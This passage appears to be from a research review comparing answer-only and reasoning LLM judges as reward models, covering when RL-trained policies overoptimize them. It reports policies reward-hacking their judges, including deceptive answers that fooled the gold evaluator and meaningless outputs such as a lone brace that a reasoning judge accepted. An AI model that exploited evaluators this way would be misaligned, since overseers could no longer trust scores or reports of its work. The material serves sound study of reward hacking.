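With answer-only judges, the training judge's average score climbed toward the maximum, and most policies eventually reached 9. The gold score rose at first and then fell steeply. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but none prevented it.

The collapse rules out the simplest account of the judges' errors, in which they are just noise. Suppose a judge's score equals the true quality X plus independent noise Z, with both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues prove that the expected quality of a response then rises with its score at a constant rate:

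Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the variance of the noise is a quarter of the variance in quality, the rate is 0.8, so a response that scores one point higher is 0.8 points better on average. If the two variances are equal, the rate is 0.5. More noise brings the rate closer to zero but can't make it negative. A judge with only this kind of error would therefore slow the policy's improvement but not reverse it. For gold quality to fall while the judge's score rises, the judge must systematically overrate some kinds of bad response, and the policy must learn to produce them.

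The gold evaluator is also a language model, so the collapse could reflect its biases rather than a real loss of quality. For math problems, a program can check the policy's answers against the correct ones. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 policies with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using answer-only judges that had no access to the correct answers. When a half-billion-parameter policy was trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of its held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% in 150 steps, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

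Training against an answer-only judge can therefore lower accuracy, which doesn't depend on an evaluator's taste. But accuracy in these runs never clearly rose before it fell, so Wang doesn't describe the result as overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' sense. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, accuracy ended where it started.

### Reasoning judges: a slow climb, then a fast one

The training judge's scores looked much the same with reasoning judges as with answer-only judges. Every policy trained against the 4- or 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge eventually received almost the highest possible score. But the gold score, which declined with answer-only judges, climbed slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then rose much faster.

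Liu and colleagues infer that the policies had to explore for a long time before discovering an effective strategy. GRPO can produce this pattern without any change in the judge, because it reinforces only responses that the policy generates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a winning strategy starts out in 1 of every 10,000 responses and that each training step raises its odds by 1%. The strategy takes 464 steps to reach 1% of responses and is still below 10% at step 700. It then reaches 50% at step 926 and 90% at step 1,146. The average score would barely move for hundreds of steps and then rise sharply, even though the odds grew at the same rate throughout.

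The training scores suggest that the reasoning judges did not prevent collapse simply by slowing training. The policies trained with them earned nearly the maximum score from their judges, which they would not have done if they had barely changed. Their gold scores also rose, whereas the policies that earned high scores from answer-only judges ended with low gold scores.

Under the noise model, two explanations remain. Either the policies found few systematic errors in the reasoning judges, or they found errors that the gold evaluator shares. Shared errors raise the gold score along with the training score, so they look the same as real improvement on the curves. The Llama policy's deceptive answers show that it had found shared errors.

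Training the reasoning judges on the gold evaluator's own reasoning also helped prevent the decline. When Liu and colleagues left out this training, the gold scores collapsed again, so having the judges reason before giving a verdict was not enough by itself.

### Would the gold score have peaked later?

Runs trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges did not peak within the training budget. This shows only that any peak would come later. A run that is still improving at step 1,200 could peak at step 1,300, at step 10,000 or never.

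The invented strategy above shows why a rising gold score offers little reassurance. A second strategy that fools the training judge but not the gold evaluator could be growing in the same way. At 1% of responses, it would hardly affect the average gold score, but a few hundred steps later it could dominate the policy's output if the training judge rated it even slightly above the strategy it replaced.

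The fitted curves from scalar reward models can't fill the gap. The second derivative of Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve, d(a − b ln d), is −b/d, which is negative, so each further unit of distance adds less gold score than the one before. A gold score that accelerates after 700 steps fits this curve only if the policy also started moving faster then. Plots against training steps don't show whether it did. If the policy moved at a steady speed, the formula fails for these runs, and any peak extrapolated from it would be meaningless.

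A decline could also stay hidden however long the run lasts. Once every response in a group receives a 9, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. The policy then stops changing, so its gold score stays the same even if the judge has serious flaws that the policy hasn't found. Testing for a later peak would therefore require both extra steps and prompts or a scoring scale on which the judge still distinguished between the responses.

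Reasoning judges do not always prevent the decline. In Liu and colleagues' own experiments, policies trained against a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge improved and then degraded, though less severely than with an answer-only judge of the same size. Raychev and colleagues, who found that answer-only judges usually trained the better policies, also observed a clear decline with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy's Elo rating, calculated from their gold evaluator's verdicts, peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, this 302-point gap means that the policy at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with the step-460 version.

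### Does a KL penalty prevent the collapse?

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues trained the Llama policy against the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge with no KL penalty and with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. They found a similar pattern of reward hacking in the gold score at every weight. This comparison matters because they trained without a KL penalty by default, so the answer-only judges might have failed only because nothing restrained the policy.

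Liu and colleagues consider this consistent with the earlier result for scalar reward models, and it partly is. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty. The penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They warned that the result might be sensitive to training settings.

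If the same rule held for the answer-only judge, a heavy enough penalty would stop the policy before the collapse. None of the four weights did. A rough calculation suggests they may have been too light. If the penalty is the weight times the KL divergence, subtracted from the judge's score, then a trick that raises the score from 6 to 9 increases the net reward as long as it adds less than 3 points of penalty. A weight of 0.1 allows up to 30 nats of KL divergence for that trick, and a weight of 0.001 allows up to 3,000.

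For comparison, in two of Wang's judge-policy pairings, the policy had moved 5 to 7 nats and 14 to 16 nats, respectively, when the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%. Those answers were at most 256 tokens long, and longer responses can accumulate more divergence. GRPO implementations also often apply the penalty separately from the normalized scores, which changes how much divergence a given gain in score can offset. Still, an allowance of 30 nats could easily leave room for a policy to exploit its judge.

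Liu and colleagues write in the appendix that policies reached high scores from the training judge when the KL penalty's weight was *larger* than 0.01. A heavier penalty should hold the training score down, so "larger" may be a slip for "smaller". If it is, the heavier penalties did restrain the policies, and the gold score suffered anyway. That would be stronger evidence against KL penalties than a test in which the weights were too small to restrain the policies.

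The test covers one judge and one policy. It shows that a penalty of ordinary size is not a dependable fix for an answer-only judge. Nobody ran the same test with a reasoning judge, where a penalty might have delayed or prevented the policy's discovery of the deceptive strategy.

### The same contrast with pairwise judges

The contrast between the two kinds of judge also appeared when they compared responses instead of scoring them. In this smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues trained an answer-only judge and a reasoning judge from Qwen3-8B on pairs of responses from the preference data of Tulu 3, an open post-training project. The gold evaluator had marked the better response in each pair. As before, they trained the reasoning judge to imitate the gold evaluator's reasoning and then trained it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for the right choice, 0 for the wrong one and −1 for an invalid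 verdict.

Liu and colleagues then trained the Llama policy with each judge, using win rates as rewards. The average win rate in a group is always one half, because every comparison has one winner and one loser, so it can't show whether the policy is improving. They therefore tracked progress by having the training judge and the gold evaluator compare the policy's responses with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4o.

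The policy trained against the reasoning judge learned to score well with the gold evaluator, again partly by giving deceptive answers. The policy trained against the answer-only judge showed severe reward hacking.

The second result bears on whether ranking protects against overoptimization by limiting the reward for a single outlier. In a group of eight with consistent verdicts, the best response wins seven comparisons and gets an advantage of 1.53, however much better the judge thinks it is. With single scores, one response that stands out from seven tied ones gets 2.65. Liu and colleagues' answer-only run shows that ranking, which one version of RRC also uses, doesn't prevent severe hacking. Ranking might still delay hacking, but the pairwise and single-score runs used different gold measures, so their curves don't show whether it did.

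In the pairwise experiment, the reasoning judge made about half as many errors on fixed pairs as the answer-only judge, and this greater accuracy could alone explain why its policy did better. The judges that scored single responses are a counterexample to that explanation. For these judges, Liu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement, scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

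| Judge | What it rates | Agreement with the gold evaluator | Gold result for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B | single responses | alpha 87.8 | peak, then collapse |
| Reasoning, 4B | single responses | alpha 85.9 | slow rise, then fast rise |
| Reasoning, 8B | single responses | alpha 89.3 | slow rise, then fast rise |
| Answer-only, 8B | pairs | 90.0% correct | severe reward hacking |
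| Reasoning, 8B | pairs | 94.8% correct | strong performance |

The 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge agreed with the gold evaluator slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but only the policies trained against the answer-only judge collapsed. Static agreement with the gold evaluator therefore doesn't explain the difference between the policies.

### What carries over to scalar reward models

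Liu and colleagues did not test a scalar reward model. Their answer-only judges are the closest substitute because they give each response a single number, the expected score, without reasoning. However, these judges have no scalar head.

There is some theoretical reason to expect generative and scalar reward models to make similar mistakes. Let h be the list of numbers that makes up the network's internal state after it reads a prompt and response. A scalar head multiplies h by a list of learned weights u and adds up the results, giving the score u·h. When a training step on the head raises the score of a preferred response with internal state h⁺, it changes the score of any other response in proportion to h·h⁺, which is large when the two internal states are similar.

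*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) derives the corresponding result for a generative reward model whose reward is the probability p of the token "Yes". For a step on the output layer that makes "Yes" more probable for the preferred response, the other response's reward changes in proportion to

p γ (h·h⁺)

The factor γ is a sum of products of probabilities, so it can't be negative. The direction of the change therefore depends on h·h⁺, as it does with a scalar head. If the network represents a bad response similarly to a good one, training on the good one raises the score of both, whichever output layer the model has.

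The derivation treats the internal states as fixed, but ordinary fine-tuning changes them too. A new scalar head can damage these states, which could still make a scalar reward model overoptimize sooner. Yang and colleagues added a text loss to limit this damage.

An answer-only judge's expected score on this scale also can't exceed 9, whereas a scalar reward model's score has no maximum. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, proxy scores kept growing roughly in proportion to d even at large distances. A policy might therefore keep exploiting a scalar reward model past the point where an answer-only judge's scores could rise no further.

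The collapse under answer-only judges is good evidence that generating a score as text doesn't by itself prevent overoptimization. It doesn't provide an estimate of when a scalar reward model's policy would peak, or how high. It is even less certain that reasoning judges would have the same advantage over scalar reward models, because Liu and colleagues measured that advantage against answer-only judges. A scalar reward model trained on the same 164,000 scores could have done better or worse than the answer-only judges.

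## Do answer-only judges ever train better policies than reasoning judges?

Answer-only judges usually trained better policies in the creative-writing study by Raychev and colleagues. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained against an answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold evaluator. Answer-only runs also lost less of their peak by the end of training. On fixed pairs of stories, though, the reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold evaluator, so a developer who chose a judge by that agreement would usually have chosen the worse one for training. Liu and colleagues found the opposite ranking, and every policy they trained against an answer-only judge collapsed. The creative-writing result rests on one training run per condition and on a gold evaluator that is itself an answer-only judge.

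### The experiment

The stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts and other users vote on them. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) turned the votes into preference pairs. Both stories in a pair answer the same prompt, each has at least 10 upvotes, and the vote counts differ by at least 25%. The winner must also be the later post, so extra time on the site can't explain its lead. The longer story won in 65% of the pairs that passed these filters, so Fein and colleagues removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. When they trained a scalar reward model without this last step, it strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs.

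Raychev and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator on some of these pairs, showing it each pair in both orders so that it wouldn't learn to favor a position. They trained the proxies on its labels for about 21,800 further pairs. The proxies have 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, with one answer-only judge and one reasoning judge at each size. The two kinds of judge were trained differently.

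The policies are Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B that write without reasoning first. Raychev and colleagues trained them with online DPO at β = 0.02, and each run covered 88,000 prompts in about 460 steps. Every 10 steps, they saved the policy's stories for a fixed set of validation prompts, giving 47 snapshots per run.

They paired the 4B judges with all four policy sizes and the 4B policy with all five judge sizes, rather than running every combination. Both sets include the 4B policy with the 4B judges, so there are eight distinct settings. With two kinds of judge, that makes 16 runs.

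At every size, the reasoning judge matched the gold evaluator's labels more often than the answer-only judge did. In Fein and colleagues' tests on Reddit stories, the reasoning judge did worse, matching the votes 72% of the time, compared with 78% for both the best answer-only judge and the best scalar reward model. That reasoning judge had learned by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1. Reasoning can therefore help or hurt a judge of fiction, depending on the training. The tests also provide a rare direct comparison between an answer-only judge and a scalar reward model on the same stories, but they used fixed pairs and did not test the policies that each would train.

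### What an Elo rating means here

A pairwise judge gives no absolute score, so Raychev and colleagues treat each snapshot as a player in a tournament. The gold evaluator compares stories from different snapshots and picks winners, and a statistical fit then finds the ratings R that best explain the results:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry model on the Elo scale used in chess. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%.

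Only differences between ratings affect the probabilities, so the fit sets one snapshot to zero and measures the others from there. Raychev and colleagues fitted several separate sets of players, which they call arenas, and ratings from different arenas can't be compared. For example, the 4B policy with the 4B reasoning judge peaks at 803 in an arena that includes policies trained against off-the-shelf judges, and at roughly 1,350 in the global arena, which contains all 16 runs. The peaks differ because the zero point and the opponents differ, not because the policy is better in the global arena. The gap between two runs can also change. In this setting, the answer-only judge leads by 158 points in the smaller arena and 135 in the global one.

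Ratings from two evaluators are also comparable only in the direction each moves during a run, because each evaluator has its own arena. A policy rated 1,800 by its training judge and 800 by the gold evaluator is therefore not overrated by 1,000 points.

### Seven settings out of eight

The table gives the answer-only judge's lead in the global arena. A negative number means that the reasoning judge trained the better policy.

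| Policy | Judges | Lead at peak | 95% interval | Lead, average of best five snapshots | Implied win rate at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | −19 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 | +94 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 | +24 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 | +159 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 | +141 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 | +25 | 56% |
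| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 | +193 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 | +243 | 85% |

The answer-only judge's average lead at the peak is 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero. The reasoning judge wins only with the smallest policy, and that difference is well within the uncertainty.

The highest of 47 noisy ratings tends to overstate a policy's quality because it favors snapshots that got lucky in their comparisons. Averaging each run's five best snapshots reduces this problem and gives the same seven wins, with a mean lead of 107 points, so the ranking doesn't depend on single lucky snapshots.

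The intervals are narrower than the real uncertainty. Raychev and colleagues calculated them by resampling the recorded match results 200 times and refitting the ratings, so they reflect how much the ratings depend on the particular comparisons in the tournament, but not how much retraining the policies would change them. That can't be estimated from one run per condition. Four of the eight settings also use the same pair of 4B judges, so an unlucky training run for the 4B reasoning judge would have affected all four. The answer-only side still leads in the four settings with other judges, but by only 41 points in two of them.

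The peak snapshots were also selected using the gold evaluator, so a developer without one would need another stopping rule.

### After the peak

Answer-only runs lost an average of 60 points between their peak and their final snapshot, while reasoning runs lost 130. The answer-only policies already led at the peak, so they finished training about 196 points ahead. A developer who kept the final version would therefore have gained more from an answer-only judge than the peak scores would suggest.

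A run can lose 60 points without declining in quality. If the ratings of its last ten snapshots fluctuate around the same value with a standard deviation of 40 points, the best of the ten will exceed the last by about 60 points on average. Fluctuations of this size are plausible. Between steps 450 and 460, the policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge fell from 577 to 501, while one trained against an off-the-shelf version of that judge rose from 414 to 542.

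The clearest decline, the 4B policy's fall from 803 to 501 under the 4B reasoning judge, is too large for this explanation. Over the same steps, 320 to 460, the training judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972. Those ratings imply that the later version would beat the earlier one 72% of the time. The evaluators rank the two versions in opposite order, so the difference between their scales can't explain the divergence.

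Not every reasoning run declined. The 4B policy trained with the 8B reasoning judge lost nothing from its best rating, which it reached at step 460. The average loss of 130 points combines runs like this one with a few that had large losses.

The six highest-rated runs, four with answer-only judges and two with reasoning judges, reached their best ratings between steps 420 and 460. Many of them may still have been improving when training stopped. Raychev and colleagues continued training some policies, but they have no ratings from the same arena for the extra steps. Their study therefore can't rule out that the answer-only runs would later have collapsed, as those of Liu and colleagues did.

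### Larger policies peaked earlier under a reasoning judge

With the 4B reasoning judge, larger policies peaked earlier. The 8B policy peaked near step 130, after about 25,000 prompts, and the 4B policy near step 320. The 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of the run. The 8B policy also reached the highest peak of the four.

With the 4B answer-only judge, the 8B policy peaked at step 450. Policy and judge size are the same in both runs, so the early peak can't be a property of large policies in general. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they did not test this. The 8B policy might also have moved further in each step, but the KL records are too unreliable to settle this. The values aren't labeled by snapshot, so Raychev and colleagues had to match them to snapshots using ratings.

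Earlier studies don't show the same pattern:

- Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against scalar reward models, and both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
- Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained policies by offline DPO and similar methods, which use no separate judge. A 1-billion-parameter policy overoptimized almost immediately, while one with 6.9 billion parameters was less prone to it.
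- Wang counted the steps until an answer-only judge's rate of accepting wrong math answers had risen 30% of the way to 100%. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, this took 17 steps for the half-billion-parameter policy and 23 for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, it took 49 and 45 steps, a difference that chance could explain.

None of these experiments used a reasoning judge, so larger policies might exploit reasoning judges sooner even though they don't exploit other judges sooner. The gap between 130 and 320 steps could also be due to chance. Wang repeated runs with different random seeds and also recorded when the acceptance rate had risen halfway to 100%. In one pairing, three runs reached that level at steps 51, 88 and 90, and a fourth hadn't reached it by step 150. That level was close to the judge's peak error rate, which makes the timing unusually variable.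 In another pairing, the four runs ranged only from step 21 to step 34. The gap between 130 and 320 steps is wide enough to suggest a trend, but it can't establish one without repeated runs.

### Equal error rates, different updates

A judge that makes fewer mistakes than another can still train a worse policy, because some mistakes harm training more than others. Raychev and colleagues show this with an identity about the DPO loss.

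Take two stories by the policy, y_g, which the gold evaluator prefers, and y_b, which it doesn't. Define

Δ = log π(y_g)/π_ref(y_g) − log π(y_b)/π_ref(y_b)

This is how far training has shifted the policy toward the better story. If the proxy agrees with the gold evaluator, the loss is ℓ₊ = −log σ(βΔ). If the proxy gets the pair backwards, the loss is ℓ₋ = −log σ(−βΔ). Differentiating with respect to the policy's weights gives

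∇ℓ₊ = −β σ(−βΔ) ∇Δ

∇ℓ₋ = +β σ(βΔ) ∇Δ

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a correct label raises Δ and a wrong label lowers it. Since σ(u) + σ(−u) = 1, the difference between the two is

∇ℓ₋ − ∇ℓ₊ = β ∇Δ

When βΔ is 0, a correct label pushes Δ up and a wrong one pushes it down, each with a strength of 0.5β. When βΔ is 2, the strengths are 0.12β and 0.88β. The two strengths add up to β in both cases, so the effect of a mistake depends only on β and on ∇Δ, the direction the weights would have to move to favor the better story. That direction differs from pair to pair, and an error rate doesn't measure it.

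Suppose two judges each get 10 pairs wrong out of 100, and every ∇Δ has length 1. The first judge's mistakes are unrelated, so their directions are random and largely cancel, leaving a sum with a typical length of √10, or about 3.2. The second judge makes all ten mistakes by preferring the same kind of opening line, so the directions coincide and the sum has length 10. After 400 such steps, the unrelated mistakes add up to about 63 and the consistent ones to 4,000. Real gradients change as the policy learns, so these numbers exaggerate the contrast, but a small consistent bias can still outweigh many random errors.

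Such preferences can visibly affect a policy's outputs. In the best snapshot of the 4B policy trained against the 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. The gold evaluator still rated this snapshot above the best one trained against the reasoning judge. It compares two stories for one prompt at a time, so it cannot detect a line that recurs across prompts.

Dropping the pairs whose two verdicts cancel out also means that equally accurate judges can produce different training data. For example, a judge that always picks whichever story comes first gets half its verdicts right on 20 difficult pairs, and the procedure drops all 20. A judge that is consistently right on 10 of those pairs and consistently wrong on the other 10 has the same accuracy, but the policy trains on all 20 labels, 10 of them wrong.

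Raychev and colleagues offer the identity only as a possible explanation. They don't have the gradients for individual pairs that would show whether the reasoning judges' mistakes were more consistent.

Research on other reward models had already found that static agreement is a weak guide to policy quality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trains. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that an accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly if it gives that policy's responses nearly equal rewards. How much the rewards vary also depends on the policy, so the best judge for one policy may not be the best for another. Neither result implies that reasoning judges in particular should train worse policies.

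### Weaker regularization raised the gold rating

Raychev and colleagues also trained policies against an answer-only judge in shorter runs of about 260 steps, setting β in the DPO loss to 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002. The smallest value, which restrains the policy least, gave the highest gold rating. Among the snapshots with KL records, the peak gold rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01.

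A smaller β lets the policy go further because the gradient from a correct label, ∇ℓ₊, weakens more slowly as Δ grows. Its strength is proportional to σ(−βΔ), which starts at 0.5. At Δ = 20, this factor has fallen to 24% of its initial value with β = 0.1, but is still at 98% with β = 0.002.

The policy with the weakest KL penalty got the highest gold rating. Overoptimization should have lowered that policy's rating the most, so the stronger penalties were mainly holding back useful learning. This fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that a KL penalty affects gold quality the way early stopping does, since stopping early hurts a run that hasn't yet peaked.

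Longer training could reverse the order. In the offline DPO experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, weakly regularized policies typically did best within the first quarter of an epoch and then got worse. Online DPO may delay this decline because it uses fresh verdicts. Their experiments also didn't include a reasoning judge. With a smaller β, the 8B policy that peaked near step 130 under a reasoning judge might have declined sooner.

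### A mixed result on medical and science questions

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested off-the-shelf judges on a different task, deciding whether an answer to a medical or scientific question meets each criterion in a list. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers used GRPO to train two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, against judges that either gave only a verdict or wrote a critique first. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then graded the trained policies on four test sets.

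Across 16 comparisons (two policies, two judges and four test sets), the verdict-only judge trained the better policy in eight and the critique-first judge in seven, with one tie. Most of the differences are small. The largest is on a set of science questions, where the Qwen2.5-1.5B policy trained with the Qwen2.5-3B judge scored 0.340 with verdicts only and 0.302 with critiques first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then base its verdict on it. The other judge, gpt-oss-20b, is a reasoning model and may have reasoned before its verdict under either prompt, which would make its half of the comparisons less informative.

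A third version of the judge, which gave its verdict before its critique, did best in 12 of the 16 cases. A language model generates text in order, so the critique couldn't have influenced the verdict. This version's advantage over the verdict-only judge must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. Either could also explain much of the difference between judging with and without a critique first. The scores are for finished policies, so they don't show whether any of these runs had passed its peak.

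## Which kind of judge holds up when answers can be checked?

In the main experiment on math problems, a policy learned to exploit a reasoning judge but not an answer-only one. Liu and colleagues found the reverse on open-ended tasks. However, the answer-only judge was twice the size of the reasoning judge and was trained on different data, and there was no sign that policies exploited two other reasoning judges in the same experiment. Reasoning judges are also better at picking the correct solution from a batch without seeing the answer.

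### A known answer as the gold measure

An evaluator of math solutions can check the final answer against a known one, as Wang did, instead of assessing quality. This check ignores the steps, so a lucky guess counts as much as a sound derivation.

Comparing answers is hard because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as 45° and π/4 radians. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three programs that compare answers by handwritten rules. The programs almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected many correct ones. On solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Hugging Face's program rejected 5% to 12% of correct answers in four math datasets and 53% in WebInstruct-Verified, a broader set that includes physics and finance. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) collected 168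 answers on which such a program disagreed with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. o3 was right on 94% of them, according to human labels.

Rejecting correct answers harms training because GRPO then pushes the policy away from them. Adding a language model as a second judge can recover some of the lost rewards. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, this judge is given the correct answer as well as the policy's. Its task is therefore much easier than the one Wang gave to answer-only judges, which had to assess solutions without the correct answer.

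The gold evaluator was GPT-4o, which also saw the correct answer. Two people checked it on 1,000 responses, and their verdicts matched GPT-4o's with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93. Kappa corrects the observed agreement, p_o, for the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

For example, if both sides call 70% of responses correct, they would agree on 58% by chance (0.7² + 0.3²), and a kappa of 0.93 means they agree on 97%. The check used ordinary model responses, not responses from a policy trained against a judge. Accuracy on six math benchmarks is a second gold measure.

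### One reasoning judge fails

Huang and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model using GRPO with no KL penalty. Hugging Face's rule-based program checked each answer first, and any answer it accepted earned the reward. The judge then checked the rejected answers and could still grant the reward. The program therefore could not protect the judge from manipulation, because it rejected nonsense answers and so passed them to the judge.

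In this setup, a response that fools the judge gets the largest GRPO advantage on problems the policy can't solve. Suppose one of eight responses fools the judge. If the other seven receive no reward, its advantage is 2.65. If four of the others are correct, five responses receive the reward, and the advantage is only 0.77.

Three of the judges have 1.5 billion parameters and reason before giving a verdict. The first is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a general reasoning model with no training as a judge. The second is the same model after Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own judgments that matched GPT-4o's. The third is general-verifier, which another team fine-tuned to check answers. A fourth judge, xVerify-3B-Ia, is answer-only and has 3 billion parameters.

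The table shows results for three training datasets. The first two score columns give the average across the six math benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint. The third gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Judge added to the rules | Reasoning first? | Trained on DeepscaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on WebInstruct-Verified | Did the policy exploit it? |
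|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 | no |
| Untrained | yes | 57.3 | – | – | no |
| Fine-tuned | yes | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 | yes, in all three runs |
| general-verifier | yes | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 | no |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | no | no average reported | – | – | no |

Adding the untrained judge raised the average from 55.0 to 57.3 and increased training time by 25.7%. The fine-tuned judge raised the average only to 55.6, although fine-tuning had made it better at judging a fixed set of answers. Among answers the rules had rejected, its precision in identifying correct ones rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

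The score of 55.6 comes from the best checkpoint and doesn't reflect a collapse later in training. After about 450 steps, the reward from the rules and the fine-tuned judge rose sharply above the reward that GPT-4o would have given. GPT-4o's reward fell steeply toward the end of training, as did benchmark accuracy. Reasoning judges can therefore produce overoptimization even by a gold measure based on known answers. The first failure wasn't a fluke, since the same judge also failed after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and 200 on WebInstruct-Verified.

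General-verifier is also a fine-tuned reasoning model, but it held up on all three datasets. Its lead over rule-based checking is least certain on GPQA-Diamond, where 3.6 points is only about seven of the 198 questions.

The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge mostly by giving answers with no mathematical content, either a single symbol or a long string of meaningless text. In one case, the correct answer was 0.3 and the policy answered with a single opening brace. In its reasoning, the judge treated the brace as the set {0.3} and a set containing one number as equivalent to that number, and it accepted the answer.

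### What "discriminative" means here

Huang and colleagues call xVerify a "discriminative" verifier, meaning a judge that gives its verdict directly, without reasoning. The term often refers to a model with a scalar head, but Chen, Yu and colleagues (*xVerify*, 2025) built this version by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and describe no new output layer. The run with xVerify therefore tests an answer-only judge, and its result doesn't carry over to scalar reward models.

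The policy didn't exploit xVerify in 550 steps. At the seven steps with published values, the average training reward exceeded GPT-4o's by at most 0.0036, or about four undeserved rewards per 1,000 responses, and the gap didn't grow. Accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 6.9% at step 50 to 21.7% at step 550. The best checkpoints from the other DeepscaleR runs scored between 15.3% and 20.4%.

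xVerify's lead of 1.3 points over the untrained reasoning judge is too small to rank the two, since AIME24 accuracy within the xVerify run dropped from 18.6% at step 300 to 16.2% at step 400 before recovering. The run also ended only 100 steps past the point where the fine-tuned reasoning judge failed. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies needed at least 700 steps to find their winning strategies, so a longer run might have exposed flaws in xVerify too.

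Several differences besides reasoning could have made xVerify harder to exploit than the fine-tuned reasoning judge. It has twice as many parameters and comes from a different model family. It was trained on 43,204 examples, with responses from 15 models to questions from 17 test sets, whereas the reasoning judge's examples came from 1,000 problems in a single dataset. GPT-4o labeled each original response twice, and people settled the disagreements and checked the harder math problems. Chen and colleagues reworded answers in over 1,000 ways to teach the judge to ignore formatting. They also told annotators to mark a response wrong if it never settled on an answer, which may have taught xVerify to reject rambling text.

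Accuracy on fixed answers doesn't explain which judges the policy exploited. On DeepscaleR answers that the rules had rejected, xVerify's precision was 84% and the fine-tuned reasoning judge's was 69%. But the untrained reasoning judge's precision was only 70%, and the policy didn't exploit it.

### Does reasoning give a policy more to exploit?

Huang and colleagues also tested the judges without training a policy. They took 471 problems and replaced the answers with 13 kinds of deceptive text, none of which solved the problem. On average, the fine-tuned reasoning judge accepted 18.8% of these answers, the untrained one 12.3%, general-verifier 7.7% and xVerify-3B-Ia 0.4%. A version of xVerify with half a billion parameters accepted 0.1%, so xVerify's robustness in this test didn't depend on the larger model's size.

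They offer two explanations. The first is that a reasoning judge generates text before its verdict, and a deceptive answer can steer that text. If a is the answer and c is a chain of reasoning, the probability that the judge accepts is

P(accept | a) = Σ_c P(c | a) · P(accept | a, c)

A deceptive answer can make a judge more likely to produce a favorable chain of reasoning, or more likely to accept the answer after a given chain. An answer-only judge has no chain to influence. The second explanation is that training on verdicts alone teaches a judge to ignore superficial features of an answer. A judge that learns to write full explanations has more to imitate and may pick up irrelevant cues.

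The lone brace fits the first explanation, because the judge's reasoning supplied the content that the answer lacked. But the formula also allows reasoning to help, since reasoning that exposes the trick makes acceptance less likely. A second published exploit fits the explanation less well, because the judge made no argument that the answer could have steered. Its reasoning broke off while copying out the meaningless text, and it then rated the two answers equivalent.

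If extra reasoning gave an attacker more to work with, models that reason at length should be easier to fool than models that reason briefly. DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models and Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models started from the same base models, which allows a comparison at four sizes:

| Parameters | Brief reasoning (Qwen2.5) | Long reasoning (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 23.7% (math version) | 12.3% |
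| 7B | 22.8% (math version) | 8.6% |
| 14B | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| 32B | 2.6% | 1.8% |

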